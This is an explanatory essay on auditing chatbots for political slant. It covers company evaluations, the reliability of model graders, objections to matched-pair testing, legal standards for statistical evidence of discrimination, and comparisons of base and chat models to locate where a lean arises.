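AI companies run larger audits of their own models. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. The question on each topic has five versions: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, emotionally charged liberal and emotionally charged conservative. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 thinking, grades the answers for five faults, including refusing without good reason, presenting political opinions as the model's own and covering one side more fully than the other.

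Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored as high as 0.107 and 0.138, and OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models improved by about 30%. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the liberal and conservative questions aren't equivalent. On immigration, the charged liberal question refers to racism and dying children, while the charged conservative one refers to an invasion and asks why the country doesn't use its military. One may be more provocative than the other. The grader also penalises a model for amplifying the user's stance, so a model that did this equally for liberals and conservatives would score poorly without favouring either side.

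OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. Most conversations with ChatGPT are not about politics, so this figure is a poor measure of how often its political answers are biased.

Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* uses 1,350 true pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, such as persuasive essays, analysis and funny stories. A grading model compares the two answers and rates either one as better or both as similarly helpful. If it gives "similarly helpful" a probability above one half, the pair counts as even-handed. The grader scores refusals and hedging separately, and an answer that complies but adds a warning does not count as a refusal.

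In November 2025 Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The conditions were not quite equal, because Claude had its usual system prompt, which includes rules on even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, scored 98.3% for even-handedness without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for the previous version, Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The improvement in even-handedness came from requests for humorous political stories and requests to convince the user of a position.

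Grok did well on Anthropic's test, but a later version gave only left-leaning arguments in 40% of its answers to the Washington Post. The same version could have produced both results, because the tests measure different things. Anthropic's measures whether a model helps both sides equally when each asks for help, while the newspaper's measured which arguments a model gives when the user hasn't taken a side. An auditor therefore has to specify which kind of slant a score refers to.

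Anthropic's headline score also doesn't show which side the failures favour. If a model scores 95%, the other 5% of pairs might all favour the left, which would be slant, or might favour each side equally often, which would be inconsistency. The grader chooses the better answer in each unequal pair, so anyone running the published code could count how often each side wins.

Both companies can train their models to do well on these tests. OpenAI built its evaluation partly for use in training, and Anthropic has published its prompts, so any developer could now train on them. A rising score may partly reflect training on this kind of question. Outside auditors therefore need pairs of prompts that the developers haven't seen.

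Anthropic's test also stops after a single reply, whereas real users often argue back. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios in which the pressure to take a stand rose over four stages. In one, a city becomes a sanctuary for immigrants and a friend insists on protecting the neighbours. The models took much firmer stands than when asked directly, averaging 4.47 on a five-point scale compared with 3.08, but their political scores hardly changed from the first stage to the last. The scores were less reliable in the later stages, where rewording a scenario changed them more.

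### When a model does the grading

Company evaluations and most large academic audits now use language models to score answers, since hiring people to read thousands of essays is slow and expensive. If the grading model is politically slanted, it may find slant where there is none or miss slant that it shares.

Khetan and Khetan tested their three graders on answers written to be clearly left-leaning, right-leaning or balanced. On a scale where 100 is the far left and −100 the far right, the balanced answer scored 15.5 on average. Claude scored 24.8 in their main test, which looks like a definite lean to the left if zero is neutral, but a slight one if 15.5 is. One balanced answer is too little to recalibrate the scale, and its writers may have misjudged the balance. The graders agreed closely with one another, but that doesn't rule out an error they all shared.

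Models seem to make the same mistake with news. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models frequently labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. Graders that do this would exaggerate a chatbot's lean to the left, although many people would expect a left-leaning grader to mistake left-leaning text for neutral.

If a grader compares two answers directly, as Anthropic's does, auditors don't have to decide where the political centre is. The grader may still rate one side's arguments as more persuasive, or be biased towards whichever answer comes first. Reversing the order of the answers would reveal a bias towards the first answer, but not a bias towards one side's arguments.

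Using graders from different companies is a partial check. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise. These percentages make the graders look more consistent than they are, because most pairs were even-handed and two graders who nearly always approve will nearly always agree. Anthropic also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. For Claude and GPT-5 it was 0.55, which is moderate.

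Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a pattern in the graders' disagreements. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer only observed that the issue was complex and never made the case the user had asked for, or in which one side got deeper arguments and better evidence. Claude failed these pairs. The two graders might well return different verdicts on the health care example. Choosing a grader therefore partly means choosing what counts as equal treatment, so an auditor should check a sample of verdicts against the judgments of people from both parties.

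### Objections to matched testing

In 1993, the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a statistical objection to studies that tested employers by sending matched pairs of real people to interviews. The two testers in a pair might differ in ways the employer noticed and the researchers did not. Heckman and Siegelman showed that a false gap can appear even when the two groups are equal on average, if one group varies more than the other.

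In an invented example, an employer hires anyone who scores at least 10, counting both the CV and a quality that the researchers can't see. That quality is equally likely to add or subtract 3 points in group A, and 1 point in group B. If the researchers give everyone a CV worth 8, half of group A score 11 and are hired, while everyone in group B scores 9 or less and is rejected. If every CV is worth 12, half of group A score 9 and are rejected, while everyone in group B is hired. The employer applies the same rule to everyone, but the study finds discrimination against group B when the CVs are weaker and against group A when they are stronger.

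This objection applies only partly to chatbot audits. A prompt has no handshake or tone of voice, and an auditor who controls the system prompt and memory controls everything the model receives. But a similar threshold affects refusals. A model may refuse no mild requests and all vicious ones, so a difference between the parties might appear only for requests in between. An auditor can therefore write each pair at several levels of hostility, much as OpenAI wrote neutral, mild and charged versions of its questions.

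The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann raises a more fundamental objection in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). She argues that a researcher can't switch a person's race while leaving everything else about them the same. The name Lakisha signals race only because of social meanings that also affect how an employer reads the address and the school on the same CV. In her view, researchers can't call a gap discrimination until they have explained what the category is and why treating people in a certain way because of it is wrong.

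The objection applies strongly to politics, where the label and the content are hard to separate. Replacing "Democratic" with "Republican" in a request to defend a party's health care policy also changes the policy, the evidence and the likely counterarguments. The requests to criticise Christianity and Islam that Phan and colleagues sent to GPT-5.5 differ only in the religion named, but some people would say that in the United States, criticising a majority religion is a different act from criticising a minority one. More careful prompts can't settle that dispute, because it is about which requests deserve equal answers.

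An auditor who changes only a few words, repeats both requests many times and finds a consistent difference in the answers can still conclude that those words caused it. Kohler-Hausmann's argument is about whether to call the cause politics and the difference unfair. Using several kinds of pair narrows that dispute. For example, it is hard to deny that a model is being politically unfair if it gives a worse answer to an identical question about voter registration because the user's biography mentions the Republican Party.

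Even that result would show only how the model behaves. When a recruiter calls Emily and ignores Lakisha, a court would examine the motives of the same person who responded to the names. No one at a chatbot's developer reads the two prompts and decides how to answer each. The developer made its choices about data, raters and instructions months earlier, and the audit does not observe them. The health care mismatch could look the same in every pair whether or not anyone had ordered it.

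## How large must a disparity be, and compared with what?

Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 400 pairs of requests, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning version, and a grader prefers the answer to the left-leaning version in 236 pairs. The gap could be due to slant or chance, since even a fair coin rarely lands heads exactly 200 times in 400 tosses. American courts faced the same uncertainty when lawyers began offering statistics as evidence of discrimination, and in 1977 the Supreme Court adopted a simple calculation to address it. But most disputes since then have been about what result to expect from a neutral decision maker.

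### Counting standard deviations

In 1972 a grand jury in Hidalgo County, Texas, indicted Rodrigo Partida for burglary with intent to rape, and a trial jury convicted him. He argued that the county kept Mexican Americans like him off its grand juries. A judge appointed commissioners, who picked the candidates by hand. Mexican Americans made up 79.1% of the county's population but only 39% (339 of 870) of the people the county summoned for grand jury service over 11 years.

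In a footnote to Castaneda v. Partida (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court compared this record with a random draw. The expected number of Mexican Americans was 870 × 0.791, or about 688. The standard deviation measures how widely random draws vary around the expected number. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the square root of the number of draws times the probabilities of the two outcomes: √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 12. The shortfall of 349 people was therefore about 29 standard deviations. The Court wrote that, with samples this large, a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that the draw was random. Chance produces a gap of at least two standard deviations about once in 20 tries, and one of at least three about once in 370. The probability of a gap as large as Hidalgo County's was below 1 in 10¹⁴⁰.

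Texas then had to explain the gap, and it called only the judge who had appointed the commissioners, not the commissioners themselves. Three of the five commissioners in Partida's case were Mexican American, but the majority refused to presume that people do not discriminate against their own group. Similarly, an investigator should not rule out an intended slant just because a developer's staff share the politics that its model disfavours.

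The calculation rules out only chance. In Hidalgo County that left few innocent explanations, because the commissioners chose every candidate and could recognise Spanish surnames. If an auditor rules out chance as the explanation for a chatbot's slant, the training text, the raters' preferences and the developer's instructions all remain possible causes.

### When a gross disparity suggests purpose

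The trucking company in Teamsters had 1,828 long-distance drivers in 1971, of whom eight were Black and five had Spanish surnames. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that fair hiring will normally produce a workforce that resembles the surrounding community over time, so a gross and long-lasting imbalance is "often a telltale sign of purposeful discrimination". The inference holds only if nobody offers a better explanation. The company blamed low turnover since Title VII took effect in 1965, but it had hired hundreds of long-distance drivers by the start of 1969. None of them was Black, a record the Court described with the appeals court's phrase "the inexorable zero".

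The government also presented witnesses, who described more than 40 specific incidents. For example, when a Black city driver in Los Angeles asked about long-distance work, a manager told him that the company was not ready. The Court warned that statistics "are not irrefutable" and that their usefulness depends on the surrounding facts.

If a chatbot refused all 200 requests for jokes about one party's leaders and none about the other's, the result would be an inexorable zero. That pattern would look more like a rule than the diffuse influence of web text, though a few one-sided refusals among the fine-tuning examples might also produce it. A 55-to-45 split across every topic would be more consistent with the influence of web text or raters' preferences. The size of a gap is still a poor guide to intent, because a manager can order a slight tilt and a large one can arise by accident.

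### McCleskey and the single case

Ten years later the Court refused to infer intent from some of the most thorough statistics it had seen. Warren McCleskey, a Black man, was on death row in Georgia for killing a white police officer during a robbery. His lawyers relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases by David Baldus and two colleagues. Defendants whose victims were white received the death penalty in 11% of cases, compared with 1% when the victims were Black. In one of Baldus's models, which controlled for 39 non-racial factors, defendants whose victims were white were still 4.3 times as likely to be sentenced to death.

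In McCleskey v. Kemp (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the Baldus study was statistically valid but ruled against McCleskey by five votes to four. He had to prove that the people who decided his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose, and he had no evidence specific to it. The majority held that death sentences differ from hiring and jury selection. An employer makes many similar decisions over the years, so an unexplained pattern can reveal its policy. Baldus had combined the verdicts of hundreds of juries, each of which sat once, weighed different facts and could not be called to explain its verdict. Because the criminal justice system depends on discretion, the majority also demanded "exceptionally clear proof" that someone had abused it.

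A chatbot is more like the employer than the juries, because one company trains the model that writes every answer. That company can also be asked to explain itself. But the model's tendencies may come from thousands of raters who each judged a few answers, much as Georgia's death sentences came from hundreds of separate juries.

McCleskey's own expert conceded that averages cannot determine what happened in a particular case. Similarly, an auditor who has found a lean across 400 pairs cannot tell one user whether slant or random variation shortened the answer about Republican health care policy. But anyone with access to the model can send it the same request a thousand times, whereas a state can't retry the same defendant before a thousand new juries.

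Baldus found the widest racial gap in death sentences among murders of moderate severity, where jurors had a real choice. In those cases, 34.4% of defendants with white victims received a death sentence, compared with 14.4% of those with Black victims. Slant in a chatbot's refusals may likewise appear only in moderately hostile requests.

### A worked audit

In the invented audit, a model with no lean would favour the left version in about 200 of the 400 pairs, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10. The observed 236 is 3.6 standard deviations above that number, and chance would produce a gap that large in either direction only about once in 3,000 audits. By the rule of thumb in Castaneda, the auditor should stop believing that the model is even-handed.

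That calculation treats every pair as independent evidence. But suppose the auditor wrote 20 pairs on each of 20 topics. A model that writes a better essay for gun control than against it will probably also write a better speech and a better joke for that side. Pairs on the same topic therefore partly repeat one another, and the simple formula overstates how much evidence the auditor has.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which is 1 + (m − 1) × ρ when every topic has the same number of pairs, m, and ρ is the correlation between pairs on the same topic. With 20 pairs per topic and a correlation of 0.2, it is 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8, so the 400 pairs carry about as much information as 83 independent ones. The variance is multiplied by 4.8 and the standard deviation by its square root, which raises the standard deviation from 10 to about 21.9. The 36 extra wins for the left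 are now about 1.6 standard deviations, and a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance in about one audit in ten.

Adding topics would help far more than adding prompts on each topic. If the auditor had spread the 400 pairs over 100 topics, with four on each, the design effect would fall to 1.6 and the result would rise to about 2.8 standard deviations. At the same correlation, the 1,350 pairs in Anthropic's evaluation, with nine on each topic, would be equivalent to about 519 independent pairs.

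An auditor needs the correction to draw a conclusion about political topics in general, of which the 20 are a sample. An auditor who claims only that the model leans left on these 20 topics can treat them as fixed and needs a smaller correction, or none. Journalists who begin a news report with "ChatGPT leans left" are almost always making the general claim.

A disparity of less than two standard deviations doesn't establish neutrality. In *Moultrie v. Martin* (1982), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit found that a single year's figures on grand jurors did not support "even a marginal inference of discrimination" because the sample was so small. It then examined seven years together. An audit of 30 prompts that finds no significant lean may likewise be too small to detect one.

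### The four-fifths rule

Standard deviations measure how sure an auditor can be that a gap exists, and with enough data an auditor can be sure of even a trivial gap. In 1978 four federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb based on the size of the gap. They would generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the regulators' term for disparate impact.

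Suppose a model helps with 90% of left-leaning requests and 80% of right-leaning ones. The ratio is 80 ÷ 90, or 0.89, so the model passes the four-fifths rule. But if the auditor sent 400 independent requests for each side, the gap is about 4.0 standard deviations and very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 50 requests for each side, the ratio is still 0.89, but the gap is 1.4 standard deviations.

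The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. If a model helps with nine of ten left-leaning requests and seven of ten right-leaning ones, the ratio is 0.78, which fails the rule. But the gap is only about 1.1 standard deviations, and changing two answers would have closed it. Under the agencies' guidelines, a smaller difference could count if it was both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one could be disregarded if it was based on small numbers.

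The four-fifths rule has another weakness for chatbots, because its result depends on whether the auditor counts help or refusals. If a model helps with 90% of liberals' requests and 80% of conservatives', the ratio is 0.89, which passes the rule. But the same model refuses 10% of liberals' requests and 20% of conservatives', and refusing conservatives twice as often sounds much worse. An auditor should therefore report both rates, the number of requests and the standard deviations, though none of these measures intent.

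### Choosing the comparison

Hazelwood, a school district in suburban St Louis, hired 405 teachers over two school years in the early 1970s, and 15 of them, or 3.7%, were Black. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the parties accepted those numbers but disagreed about what to compare them with. The trial judge had compared the district's teachers with its pupils, about 2% of whom were Black, and found no sign of discrimination. The justices rejected that comparison because pupils are not candidates for teaching jobs. They said the district's teachers should be compared with qualified teachers in the area from which Hazelwood could recruit.

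The parties still disagreed about the boundaries of the area. The government included the city of St Louis, which brought the Black share of teachers to 15.4%. At that share, Hazelwood would have hired about 62 Black teachers, and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. The district wanted to leave the city out because the city's schools had a policy of trying to keep their teaching staff 50% Black. In the rest of the county the share was 5.7%, so the expected number was 23 and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. Whether the district's 15 Black hires were powerful or fairly weak evidence of discrimination depended on which area was used, and the Court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide.

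Justice John Paul Stevens would have ruled against the district at once. He noted that a third of its new teachers lived in the city when it hired them, and he thought that even 15 hires where 23 were expected pointed towards discrimination. Justice White (1977), who also discussed Hazelwood in his opinion in the companion case *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, had reservations about the majority's relative neglect of figures on actual applicants.

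For a chatbot, the baseline takes the place of Hazelwood's labour market. Suppose a model answers 400 policy questions on separate topics and takes the left-leaning position 240 times. Most Americans prefer the left-leaning position on 58% of those questions, and most of the relevant experts prefer it on 70%. If we treat each answer as a separate draw, as the Court treated each hire, we reach three different conclusions.

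| Baseline | Left-leaning answers expected | How far 240 is from expectation | Apparent lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of both sides | 200 | 4.0 standard deviations above | Left |
| Public opinion | 232 | 0.8 standard deviations above | None detectable |
| Expert consensus | 280 | 4.4 standard deviations below | Right |

Equal treatment suits requests for help, such as writing a speech for or against gun control, because the auditor doesn't have to decide which side is right. Similarly, another comparison in Teamsters covered only people who already had driving jobs at the company. Of the white drivers, 62% had long-distance work, compared with 7% of the Black and Spanish-surnamed drivers, so it mattered much less who in the wider population could drive a truck. Equal treatment works badly for questions with a correct answer. For example, a model that gives equal support to the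 claims that vaccines do and do not cause autism is inaccurate.

Public opinion is a more natural standard for questions of value, and polls make it easy to measure. But it varies by year and place, so the same model could be neutral in Denmark and left-wing in Texas. The choice of questions can also bring public opinion into an audit unnoticed, as it did when the replication of the Washington Post's test left out "fringe" ones.

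Expert consensus is the closest equivalent to Hazelwood's pool of qualified teachers. The justices explained that comparison with the general population had worked for truck drivers because many people can drive a truck or easily learn to, whereas teaching requires particular qualifications. Economists are similarly better placed than the public to judge whether a tariff raises prices, but they have no special authority on whether protecting a steel town is worth the higher prices. If a profession's views partly reflect the politics of the people it recruits, using it as the benchmark may also create a problem like the city's 50% policy, because a model that shared the profession's lean would look neutral.

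An auditor who can check a model's answers can measure its factual accuracy without a pool of people for comparison, by counting its errors and seeing which side they help. The result still depends on which claims the auditor selects. If a model corrects 30 false statements by Republicans and 15 by Democrats, it may be harsher on Republicans, or the auditor may have supplied twice as many false statements from them. Comparing the share of each party's false statements that the model corrects avoids this mistake, but agreeing on which political statements are false remains difficult. The federal order against "woke AI" requires models to be both truthful and nonpartisan, so an agency could reach opposite conclusions about the same model by testing for accuracy in one audit and equal treatment in the next.

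When the question is intent, the most useful baseline is often the one the developer adopted. If a company trained its model to follow expert opinion and got the 240 answers above, it was trying to move the model further left than it went, but perhaps only because it wanted accuracy. A company that had promised equal treatment and got the same answers would have more to explain, because it couldn't say it was aiming for something else, though it may have missed its target by accident.

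### Controls that carry the bias

A developer can accept the baseline and still argue that the two sets of requests differed in some legitimate way, for example that the right-leaning ones were vaguer or ruder. The usual response is to control for that difference, either by comparing only requests that are similarly vague or rude, or by using regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Baldus did this with his 39 factors. Controlling for a factor gives misleading results if the factor is itself a product of the bias.

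Two economists disagreed about what to control for in Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard, in which a group opposed to racial preferences accused the university of discriminating against Asian American applicants. Harvard's admissions staff gave every applicant a "personal rating" for qualities such as kindness and courage, and Asian Americans received lower ratings on average. Peter Arcidiacono, the group's expert, left the rating out of his main model because he believed race had influenced it, and found that Asian Americans had a lower chance of admission than similar white applicants. David Card, Harvard's expert, included the rating because he thought it captured real information about applicants that grades and test scores missed, and found no significant penalty overall.

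Including the ratings hides discrimination if prejudice lowered them, while omitting them makes a legitimate distinction look like discrimination if they reflected real differences in, say, teachers' recommendations. The trial judge considered models with and without the ratings, and in 2019 she found no intentional discrimination against Asian Americans. The Supreme Court ruled against Harvard in 2023 because the university openly used race in admissions, and did not settle the economists' dispute.

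A tainted control can completely hide a gap. In a hypothetical audit, a chatbot gives full answers to 80 of 100 left-leaning requests and 60 of 100 right-leaning ones. The developer replies that the model is just stricter with unreasonable requests, and has the model rate all 200 for reasonableness.

| The model's own rating of the request | Full answers to left-leaning requests | Full answers to right-leaning requests |
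|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 72 of 80 (90%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Unreasonable | 8 of 20 (40%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| All requests | 80 of 100 (80%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

Among requests with the same rating, the model treats the two sides identically. The whole gap arises because it rated twice as many left-leaning as right-leaning requests reasonable. If the right-leaning requests were in fact more abusive, the developer has a good defense. But if the auditor had matched the requests carefully, the model is still slanted, in its ratings rather than its answers.

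*Exploring the Jungle of Bias* (Jenny, Billeter and colleagues, 2024) examined a similar problem in language models' ratings of arguments from political debates. A gap between the parties' scores could arise through a confounder, which affects the rating and is associated with party for some other reason, such as experience if one party happened to send more experienced debaters. It could also arise through a mediator, a quality through which party itself affects the rating, such as perceived clarity if the model judged a speech less clear because a Republican gave it. The team used prompts to extract the attributes that contributed to a model's decisions and mapped the dependencies among them in an "activity dependency network."

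The researchers concluded that such attributes, along with misalignment in the model, explained at least part of the difference in treatment. Their approach can help an auditor choose what to test, since a gap explained by perceived clarity calls for a different test from one explained by tone. But it doesn't show that the attributes are legitimate reasons for the difference, because a model that favours one party might also describe that party's speakers as clearer, just as Harvard's staff might have described white applicants as kinder.

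An auditor can safely control for anything fixed before the model reacted to the politics of a request, such as the request's length, language and position in the prompt. Ratings from the model, or from a grader with a similar background, are riskier to use as controls. Independent ratings from people in both parties help, if the raters see the requests with the party names removed. If the raters can't agree, the auditor can publish the result with and without the disputed control, so readers can see how much the result depends on it.

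The decision maker must also have used the factor that supposedly explains the gap. In Castaneda, Texas suggested that differences in schooling explained why Mexican Americans were underrepresented among the people summoned. But they still made up 65% of the county's adults over 25 with some schooling, compared with 39% of the people summoned. The majority preferred not to rely on that calculation because nothing in the record showed that the commissioners had screened candidates for literacy. Similarly, a developer that blames rude requests for its model's refusals should be able to show that rudeness also affects refusals of nonpolitical requests.

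### Maps drawn without politics

Another way to find a baseline is to run a neutral process many times and see what it produces, as researchers have done with election districts. State legislatures redraw their districts after each census, often to help the party in power. Jowei Chen and Jonathan Rodden showed in *Unintentional Gerrymandering* (2013) that a map can favour one party even if nobody intends it to. They had a computer draw districts in several states without political information, then added up how each district's residents had voted in the 2000 presidential election. In many states the neutral maps favoured Republicans, because Democrats were concentrated in cities.

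In a state with three equal districts, Democrats could win the city by 80% to 20% and lose the other two districts by 65% to 35%. They would then have half the votes but only one of the three seats. An observer who expected half the votes to produce half the seats would blame the mapmaker for a Republican advantage that came from where people live.

Simulated district maps show how much of a partisan lean can result from geography and neutral districting rules. If thousands of neutral maps give Republicans seven to nine seats and the legislature's map gives them eight, the comparison shows no sign of partisan line-drawing. If the legislature's map gives them eleven, geography and the neutral rules do not fully explain the result.

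A comparable test for a language model would need an ensemble of neutrally trained models. A developer would write rules, with no reference to politics, for filtering the text, recruiting raters and rewarding answers. It would then train many models under those rules, varying what the rules left to chance, such as the order of the training text and which raters saw which answers. The political leans of these models would form the baseline. The politics of the web would affect those leans, much as a state's geography affects simulated maps, so a released model whose lean fell within their range would give no reason to suspect a deliberate tilt.

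If the released model came from the same process as 19 neutral ones, it would have a one in 20 chance of being the furthest left of the 20. An ensemble therefore needs at least 19 neutral models to reach the conventional 5% threshold for a lean in one direction, and 99 to reach 1%. Software can draw a district map in moments, but training even one leading language model is very expensive. Developers could use smaller models, or repeat only the later training from a shared base model, but these ensembles might behave differently from the released product. Rival companies' chatbots are a poor substitute because any of them might have an intended slant.

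### Whose goals define a neutral map

Recent decisions have made simulated maps much harder to use as evidence of racial intent. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP* (2024), challengers accused South Carolina of sorting voters by race when it drew its First Congressional District. Their expert, Kosuke Imai, simulated maps without using racial or partisan information. On average, the First District in those maps had a larger share of Black residents of voting age than the real one. The majority found a "fatal omission" in this evidence because Imai had not designed his simulations to produce a fairly safe Republican seat, which the legislature said it had wanted.

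That goal could explain the missing Black voters without any racial motive, because roughly 90% of Black voters in the state had supported the Democratic presidential candidate. Justice Thomas observed in a separate opinion that sorting voters by party can then look the same as sorting them by race. The U.S. Supreme Court also presumes that a legislature acted in good faith, so challengers have to separate race from politics.

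In April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) extended this reasoning in Louisiana v. Callais to claims under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which prohibits racial discrimination in voting. Challengers usually offer alternative maps to show that a state could have given minority voters a better chance of electing their candidates. They may no longer use race to draw those maps, and the maps must meet all of the state's lawful goals as well as the state's own map does. Those goals can include a specific margin of victory for particular incumbents. Simulations can still help a challenger. If the state's own criteria produce many maps with majority-minority districts, and the state rejects them all without a legitimate reason, the Court's majority accepts a strong inference of racial motive.

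Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that a state without "smoking-gun evidence" against it now "need do nothing more than announce a partisan gerrymander", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026). Outside voting law too, a defendant can more easily look neutral if it can set the baseline for comparison by naming its own goals.

A developer couldn't borrow Louisiana's defence directly. Helping a party is the lawful explanation in a redistricting case, but in an inquiry into political slant it would be an admission of intent. A developer could, however, name goals that correlate with politics, such as accuracy, civility or avoiding medical misinformation. An investigator who trains an ensemble of neutral models without any of those goals makes an omission like Imai's. If the released model then falls outside the ensemble's range, the difference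 may come from the pursuit of accuracy, as the left lean of Fulay and colleagues' truthfulness models suggests. The neutral models therefore have to pursue the developer's legitimate goals too.

The investigator need not defer as much as the Supreme Court did, because the Court was protecting elected legislatures from federal judges. Unlike most challengers to a map, a developer also has the training data and computers needed to build the comparison. The developer should not be free to choose its goals after seeing the results, since almost any lean is a side effect of something. The investigator can consider only goals that the developer wrote down before training, and check that the developer also pursued them when they hurt the other political side.

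## At which stage of training does the lean appear, and does that show intent?

Training an ensemble of neutral models would be expensive, but some useful comparison models already exist. Several developers publish the base model as well as the chat model they made from it. An investigator can give both models the same political test and attribute the difference to post-training.

Suppose the chatbot in the invented audit, which gave the left the better answer in 59% of pairs, has a published base model that does so in 51%. Post-training then added eight of the nine points above an even split. If the developer also released copies of the model saved during training, called checkpoints, the investigator can see how many of those eight points each stage of post-training added. A score of 52% after fine-tuning on example answers and 59% after training on preferences would point to the preference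 data.

Comparing the stages of training helps an investigator decide where to look, but it doesn't show whether the developer intended the lean. Staff have much closer control over the post-training material than over the text behind a base model, but this doesn't establish that a lean that appears in post-training was intended or that one that appears in pretraining was an accident.

### Early comparisons

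Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, deliberately changed the pretraining text and measured how far the lean moved. They assembled six collections of similar size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites, and the same three categories from Reddit. They continued pretraining two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each collection, then gave the resulting models the Political Compass Test. Left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (authoritarian) to −3.03 (libertarian) on a scale from −10 to 10.

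Most of the shifts were much smaller. On average, social media text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news moved it by 0.64. Because Feng and colleagues controlled which text each model was trained on, their experiment shows that the text caused the shifts, whereas Ceron's study shows only a correlation. But they used concentrated partisan text on small models, and ordinary web collections are mostly neutral.

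A year later, a comparison of base and chat models seemed to point to post-training as the stage where the lean appears. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chat models, ten times each. On most of the questionnaires, most of the models scored left of centre. Five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families did not show this lean.

Rozado called the base-model results inconclusive, for good reason. On average, 42% of the base models' answers were invalid, compared with 11% of the chat models'. The program that sorted answers into "agree" or "disagree" matched Rozado's reading 93% of the time for chat models but only 56% of the time for base models. A model that often produces nonsense may score near the centre because its errors cancel out.

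Fulay and colleagues then examined one component of post-training, the reward model. Their truthfulness models came to score left-leaning statements higher, but partisan raters could not have caused this lean because the base models had not been trained on human preference data. The lean was strongest on climate, energy and labour unions, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. The researchers suggested that the models might have learned during pretraining which issues are politically charged. If so, the lean originated in pretraining even though it appeared in post-training.

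### Seven base models and their chat versions

The most detailed recent comparison concerns countries rather than parties. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested the base and chat versions of seven small open models, each from a different company. Three companies are Western (Meta and Google in the United States, Mistral in France) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baichuan, Zhipu and 01.AI).

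The researchers wrote 79 short accounts of international disputes with blanks for two countries' names, which they filled from 28 pairs of countries. In one account, a military aircraft from the first country enters the second country's airspace, and the second country shoots it down. The model had to choose which country, A or B, had acted more justifiably. The researchers presented each pair of names in both orders and wrote versions in which the aggressor and defender swapped places.

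They also asked which country had acted *less* justifiably. A model that favours China should pick China for the first question and the other country for the second, whereas a model biased towards the letter A will pick A both times. Only 31 of the 79 scenarios produced the expected reversal in at least 70% of model-language combinations, and the main results use those 31. With the threshold at 50%, 75 scenarios qualified and the effects kept the same direction.

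Bladon and Bent recorded the probability that each model assigned to A and to B, rather than counting answers. Their score is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Zero means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of China, and −1 means the same odds against it.

Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most. Its base version scored −0.15, a gap from zero that chance could easily explain (p = 0.15), and its chat version scored +2.91. These scores are natural logarithms of odds. The odds of favouring China were about 0.86 to 1 for the base model and 18.4 to 1 for the chat model, so post-training multiplied them by about 21. The paper's abstract describes an 18-fold shift, but 18 is the chat model's odds rather than the change.

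| Chinese model | Base version | Chat version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

All three Western models moved against China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. Six of the seven models, all but Yi, therefore shifted towards their maker's side. If the direction of each shift were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight (binomial test, p = 0.125). A t-test, which also takes the size of each shift into account, gives p = 0.032. Only the t-test result is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, and seven models are too few to give much clearer evidence.

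GLM 4 weakens the pattern further. Unlike the other six base models, its base version had strong preferences among countries, and post-training reduced them. Bladon and Bent could not tell whether Zhipu had already trained this "base" model on instructions, so they left it out of their claim that base models are nearly neutral, but they still counted it among the models that shifted towards their maker's side. Without GLM 4, five of six models shifted that way, and the binomial p-value rises to about 0.22.

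Calling the remaining base models "nearly neutral" is also generous. Their scores ran from −0.15 to −0.73, and −0.73 means odds of about two to one against China. Mistral's base model put only 0.04% of its probability on A or B, so its score is hard to interpret. Qwen is the clearest case because both versions nearly always answered in the required form.

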